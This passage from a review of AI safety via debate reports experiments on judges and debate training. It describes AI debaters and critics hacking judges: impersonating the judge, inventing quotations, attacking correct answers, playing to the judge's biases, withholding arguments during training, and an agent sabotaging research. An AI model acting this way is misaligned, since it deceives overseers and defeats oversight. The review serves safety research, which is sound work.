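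Requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among panels in which most judges began with a true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve results under any of the rules. A developer who wants to use several AI judges would do better to start with different models that vote separately than with more copies of the same model.

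### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked at what the debaters seem to believe. They put moral dilemmas and contentious questions to four models several times, in different words, and kept 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

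All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand. But another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what their writers believed, and it preferred those that went against the writer's beliefs. It rated these arguments clearer and more relevant, and they contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, but they are unsure whether the comparison holds for AI.

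They see the higher win rates as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that debaters defending their own beliefs were often defending the judge's as well. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating and whichever side each was on. It probably shared many of the debaters' opinions, since the models learned from similar text. The better-written arguments could then have lost because they supported the answer the judge already tended to reject.

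These questions also had no agreed right answers, so the experiment could measure win rates but not accuracy. When a model sincerely believes something false, its sincerity will make it argue more persuasively for the wrong side.

Two other results are more worrying for debate. One is that when the debaters took turns, so that the second could reply to the first in every round, the second speaker won far more often than chance in five of the six pairings. By Kovařík and Carey's test, a format whose results depend this much on speaking order is probably not tracking the truth. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 experiments by having both debaters write at the same time.

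The other result is that models allowed to choose which side to defend often switched from their own answer to the one the judge would like. The researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with the model's answer, such as a vengeful person who approved of vigilantes, and then asked the model to choose a side. Without that description, the models rarely switched. Irving and colleagues had hoped that debaters free to choose would both pick the truth, but these models tended to pick whatever they expected the judge to accept, even without training in debate.

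## Training debaters against a judge with predictable errors

Some models already choose the side they expect the judge to like, and training would reward them for getting better at it. Tyre and Wentworth think this undermines AI debate. They compare debate to an efficient market whose customers are wrong about what they want. Suppose people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they get. Manufacturers will make more lollipops than people would buy if they knew better, and competition will push the price down to the cost of making one. The market is efficient but doesn't give people what is good for them. In the same way, skilled debaters would cater to a judge's mistakes.

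Their argument has three premises:

1. Trained debaters make whichever argument gives them the best chance of winning before the judge they trained with.
2. On some questions, a false or invalid argument appeals to that judge more than the correct reply does.
3. Sufficiently skilled debaters will find those questions and arguments.

If all three premises are true, the dishonest debater wins on those questions, and does so more reliably as the debaters improve. Tyre and Wentworth conclude that debate is robust only if the second premise is false for every question, which they doubt given what they know of human psychology. They concede that questions where it is true might be too rare to matter in practice, but they wouldn't want a safety method to depend on that.

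Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors rather than by being right. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of arguments. If the errors are random, a debater can't exploit them. But suppose the judge is wrong whenever a bad argument cites a Nobel laureate, and 10% of arguments before training are bad ones that do. A test before training would show the same accuracy in both cases, but in the second, training would lead debaters to cite a laureate in every bad argument, and the judge would get all of those wrong.

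The opponent can respond by exposing the trick. A lollipop maker's rivals may gain little by telling customers that sweets are disappointing, but a debater gains immediately by telling the judge that the laureate's prize was in an unrelated field. For this to work, the judge must understand the objection and give it more weight than an argument that may still feel convincing. The judge must also reject the same objection when it is false, because a dishonest debater can make it too. In the toy model's terms, the judge must keep accepting valid objections much more often than spurious ones while both debaters practise.

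Tyre and Wentworth add that a true explanation is often longer than the falsehood it refutes. If an honest debater needs a chapter of economics to answer a slogan, the opponent can search the whole chapter for something that sounds like a flaw.

### Slanted debates about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether slanted presentation sways human judges. AI models debated who was guilty in four short detective stories. One accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Neither was allowed to invent facts. Each debate had a plain version and several slanted versions, in which one side used one of four techniques designed to exploit a known bias. In half of the slanted versions, the side accusing the culprit used the technique. Each of the 369 participants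 read one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit.

Slanting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching which side slants would therefore change a side's chance of winning by about 17 points. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that any particular technique works.

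The researchers had also selected debates that were likely to show an effect. They tried each slanted debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge changed its verdict towards the slanted side and none changed the other way. Unselected debates might have shown a smaller effect. But the result is still relevant to trained debaters, because training would select persuasive arguments much more thoroughly.

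A more important limitation is that the opponent never responded to the slant, because the researchers rewrote only the slanted side's speeches and kept the other side's from the plain version. The experiment therefore shows that an exploit can work when nobody points it out. It didn't test whether the exploit still works when the opponent does point it out, or what happens when both sides slant their arguments, as they would probably learn to do in training.

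Noticing the slant may have helped. The 88 people who later identified the slanted side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But Liu and colleagues asked about slanting after the verdict, and people may have been more willing to accuse a side they had already rejected.

Truth seems to have had little advantage in these debates. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about half the time overall. The speaking order was fixed for each story, so the difference may have arisen only because two of the four stories were easier. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who did not. Instructing judges to look for such evidence might help, but nobody has tested this.

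### Training a generator and a critic together

The debaters in the detective stories slanted their arguments because the researchers told them to. Training experiments can show whether models learn to do this without being told. Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported an improvement in 2024, but its debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions, and half of those answers were wrong. Training could therefore improve the models' arguments but not their choice of answers.

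Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model that chose its own answers. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is a form of training in which an AI judge provides the reward. The team, at Google DeepMind, used mathematics problems similar to those in a competition for strong American school students. In each debate:

1. A generator wrote a solution.
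2. A critic, which was the same model with different instructions, read the solution and commented on it.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The generator's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. A generator that won six votes out of eight earned 0.75, and its critic earned 0.25.

Training updated the generator and critic together but never changed the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

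The team compared debate with two other training methods. In one, the judge saw only the generator's solution, and in the other, the reward came from the true answers. The table shows accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% | falls |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% | stays near the peak |
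| True answers | 77.3% | levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between judge-only training and training on the true answers, but that is only two percentage points. The difference after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the judge kept giving higher rewards while the generator's accuracy fell, so a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training and would probably end up with a model well below 72.6%. With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth about as well late in training as they had earlier.

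Without a critic, the generator learned to insert passages in which it impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such passages. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator did not learn to impersonate them when it trained with a critic, although Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

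They also found evidence that tricks for fooling the judge generalize to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. When the reward came from the true answers, the model did much better on its training problems than on new ones. When it came from the judge, this gap was smaller. This may be because a mathematical method works only on some problems, while a passage that fools the judge works on nearly all of them. If so, a model might learn to fool the judge everywhere from even a small number of problems on which the judge can be fooled.

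In another test, the team instructed generators to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and these generators reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. This also happened without a critic, so the opponent can't be the explanation, even though the result looks like support for the idea that honesty is easier than lying. A model that had acquired its own goal might also resist training more than one that was only instructed to give wrong answers.

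### Critics that learn to hack the judge

The successful runs limited the length of the critic's comments. In preliminary runs without a limit, the comments grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The team then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, which restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

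This failure was easy to detect because a critic that rejects almost every solution must often be wrong when most are correct. A trick that won only a few extra debates would be much harder to notice without an answer key. The 150-word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Even with the limit, the critic learned to attack correct solutions. Its usual instructions told it to confirm that a solution was right if it found no important flaw. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did. Instead, like the unscrupulous critic in the toy model, it pointed to skipped steps or to ambiguities such as whether a number had to be real. The judge usually wasn't persuaded by the quibbles about wording.

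When the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, critics learned to invent quotations from the generator's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised its accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Replies gave no advantage with the normal judge, and they had made no measurable difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. A reply may therefore matter mainly when the judge can't check the criticism alone. The generators also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in their replies.

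Two further experiments tested whether a critic that knows the truth can get a judge to accept it. In one, the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this well. In the other, it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The difficulty was therefore in getting the judge to recognize the truth rather than in finding it. The judge may have been too unlikely to change its verdict, or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

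Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, found more judge hacking in a similar experiment on competition mathematics. The debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the weaker judge was a smaller Llama model with 8 billion. The proposer, equivalent to Kenton's generator, became more accurate during training. With the weaker judge, it did better than a proposer trained without a critic but worse than one trained on the true answers.

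Meanwhile, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one version, after about 50 training steps, it rejected many more correct proposals because the critic had learned to denounce every proposal in harsh, emotional language. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the proposer in the first and attack only in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge also became worse, but more slowly.

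One possible reason the proposer kept improving while the judge got worse is that correct proposals still won more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of correct proposals and 98% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are nearly useless for deciding whether to trust a particular answer, but a correct proposal is still five times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training still favours correct proposals. This would be enough for a developer who wants only a better proposer and ignores the verdicts, but dangerous for one who treats a won debate as a safety check or later uses the critic to review other work.

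Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and Wells's team had limited the length of its reasoning. But the experiments also used different judges and rules, and Wells and colleagues ran each version only once, so the cause is uncertain. The experiments consistently show that a critic rewarded only for rejections will learn to attack correct answers. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critics for objections that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a robust method or just move the problem elsewhere.

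It is also unclear how much training the critic needs. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 answers to each of ten programming problems and selecting those that did best. When they selected answers using a judge without a critic, the proposer won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and optimising the critic as well made no significant difference. Kenton's team, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic was no better than none. If Gould's result holds for more problems, developers could get much of the benefit without teaching a critic to deceive.

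Training problems remain even with a protocol designed to handle difficult arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on one such protocol, the prover-estimator game, and found misaligned incentives in practice, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### What determines how quickly a judge is fooled

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether hacking depends more on the judge's own ability or on the gap in ability between the judge and the model it supervises. Wang trained two small models on school arithmetic problems, using several judges and no critic. With one judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

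Many of the answers that fooled the judges were fluent and nearly correct. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it. A critic could expose this error in one line, so debate should catch mistakes like it.

Wang called a judge half fooled once it accepted about half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. A judge with 3 billion parameters reached this point after about 26 training steps when supervising a model with 0.5 billion, while a judge with 7 billion took about 90 steps when supervising a model with 1.5 billion. The smaller judge was further ahead of the model it supervised, so if the size of that lead determined how long a judge lasted, it should have lasted at least as long as the larger one.

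Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start also tended to be less deeply fooled by the end. This suggests testing a judge's accuracy before training instead of assuming that any judge larger than the model is good enough. But Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations formally. The judge was also at least as large as the model in nearly all of them, whereas overseers of advanced AI would be weaker than the model they oversee.

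### Juries and allowances for human error

One proposed defence is to use several judges with different blind spots. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, calls this "debate-by-jury". Debaters can tailor their arguments to a single judge's weaknesses, but an argument that fools most of a jury should be harder to find. Voudouris warns that this works only if the jurors' errors are fairly independent, and that a jury can amplify biases its members share.

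If a misleading argument has a 20% chance of fooling each of five jurors, independently, it will fool a majority about 6% of the time. But if it would fool most people individually, a majority is more likely to be fooled than a single juror, as with the mock juries in close cases.

Training makes it harder to rely on jurors' errors being independent. If a debater always faces the same five jurors and can try 100 different arguments, each with a 6% chance of fooling a majority, it is almost certain to find one that works. Drawing new jurors for each debate would help, because the debater would have to find arguments that fool people in general, though some such arguments probably exist.

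Independent AI judges are harder to find, since many models learn from similar text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that correlated errors undermine panels of AI judges. This may help explain why no panel arrangement significantly improved AI judges' accuracy in tests by Carro and colleagues.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes changing the rules of debate instead. Suppose people answer at most 1% of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may reject the human answers to up to 1% of questions and replace them with whatever he likes. With perfect debaters, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors in any 1% of the answers.

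Bob's list of distrusted questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it comes up, much as in cross-examination. The overseers can also ask the copy about a random sample of questions to check that it rejects no more than 1% of them.

The difficulty is deciding which questions the 1% error rate covers. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but debaters could steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. If overseers instead define the rate over the questions that arise in debates, they have to assume that people answer 99% of those correctly, however strange they are.

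Wei Dai, commenting on the post, argued that the allowance could let Bob replace every answer Alice needs. In a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, an allowance of 1% of all possible programs could include every program relevant to the question. Dai also asked how anyone could measure the human error rate on questions with no known answers.

Irving replied that overseers could sometimes compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that had more time. Otherwise, they could raise the allowance until the system stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It sets the allowance according to how much error the system can tolerate, and people may make more errors than that.

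### Where a safety case needs truth to win

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The sketch by UK AISI concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument for safety makes four main claims:

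1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes few mistakes.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Only the second claim depends on true answers winning debates. UK AISI defends it by imagining an exhaustive debate in which the judge considers every possible argument and counterargument. For this defence to work, the exhaustive debate must usually reach the truth. Real debates must also give nearly the same results as the exhaustive one, so obfuscated arguments must not win.

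That could fail even if the judge heard everything. An experienced researcher may correctly sense that an experiment is unpromising without being able to give a step-by-step argument. A false argument may use a word in two senses, as in the iceberg debates, and a judge who sees each sub-claim separately wouldn't notice. The results must also be stable under small errors in the probabilities, and neither the human judges nor the models that imitate them during training can make too many systematic errors.

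UK AISI expects good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Developers could test judges on mathematical problems with known answers, but good results on those problems might not carry over to questions without known answers. They could also try to choose better judges, give them better tools, or forbid debaters from making the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge.

The first claim has a different weakness, because a model might deliberately avoid certain arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might know of a decisive objection but never make it. The honest side could then have a winning strategy that it never uses, and training would seem to have reached an equilibrium because the models had stopped improving. The sketch requires evidence that this isn't happening, but UK AISI says nobody yet knows how to get reliable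 evidence of that kind.

For the fourth claim, the sketch assumes that any remaining error could be the most harmful one possible. It therefore checks the agent's final paper more strictly, requiring it to pass several debates before anyone uses it. If each debate wrongly approved 10% of bad papers at random, only 0.1% would pass three. But a paper that exploited a fixed blind spot in the judge could pass all three, so the judge still needs to be free of exploitable errors. Holland and colleagues also point out that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true statements the debaters selected.

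*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases such as this one differ considerably from those in established safety-critical industries, where a safety case is meant to help people identify and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. It argues that alignment researchers rarely give this purpose enough consideration. The sketch does include continued training and checks during use, but it focuses on whether the system gives correct answers, not on all the ways its use could cause harm.

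In 2025, UK AISI did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from its sketch. Results from Kenton and colleagues have since given the second claim some support, but only for mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. The agent in the sketch would also work on research questions that have no answer key.
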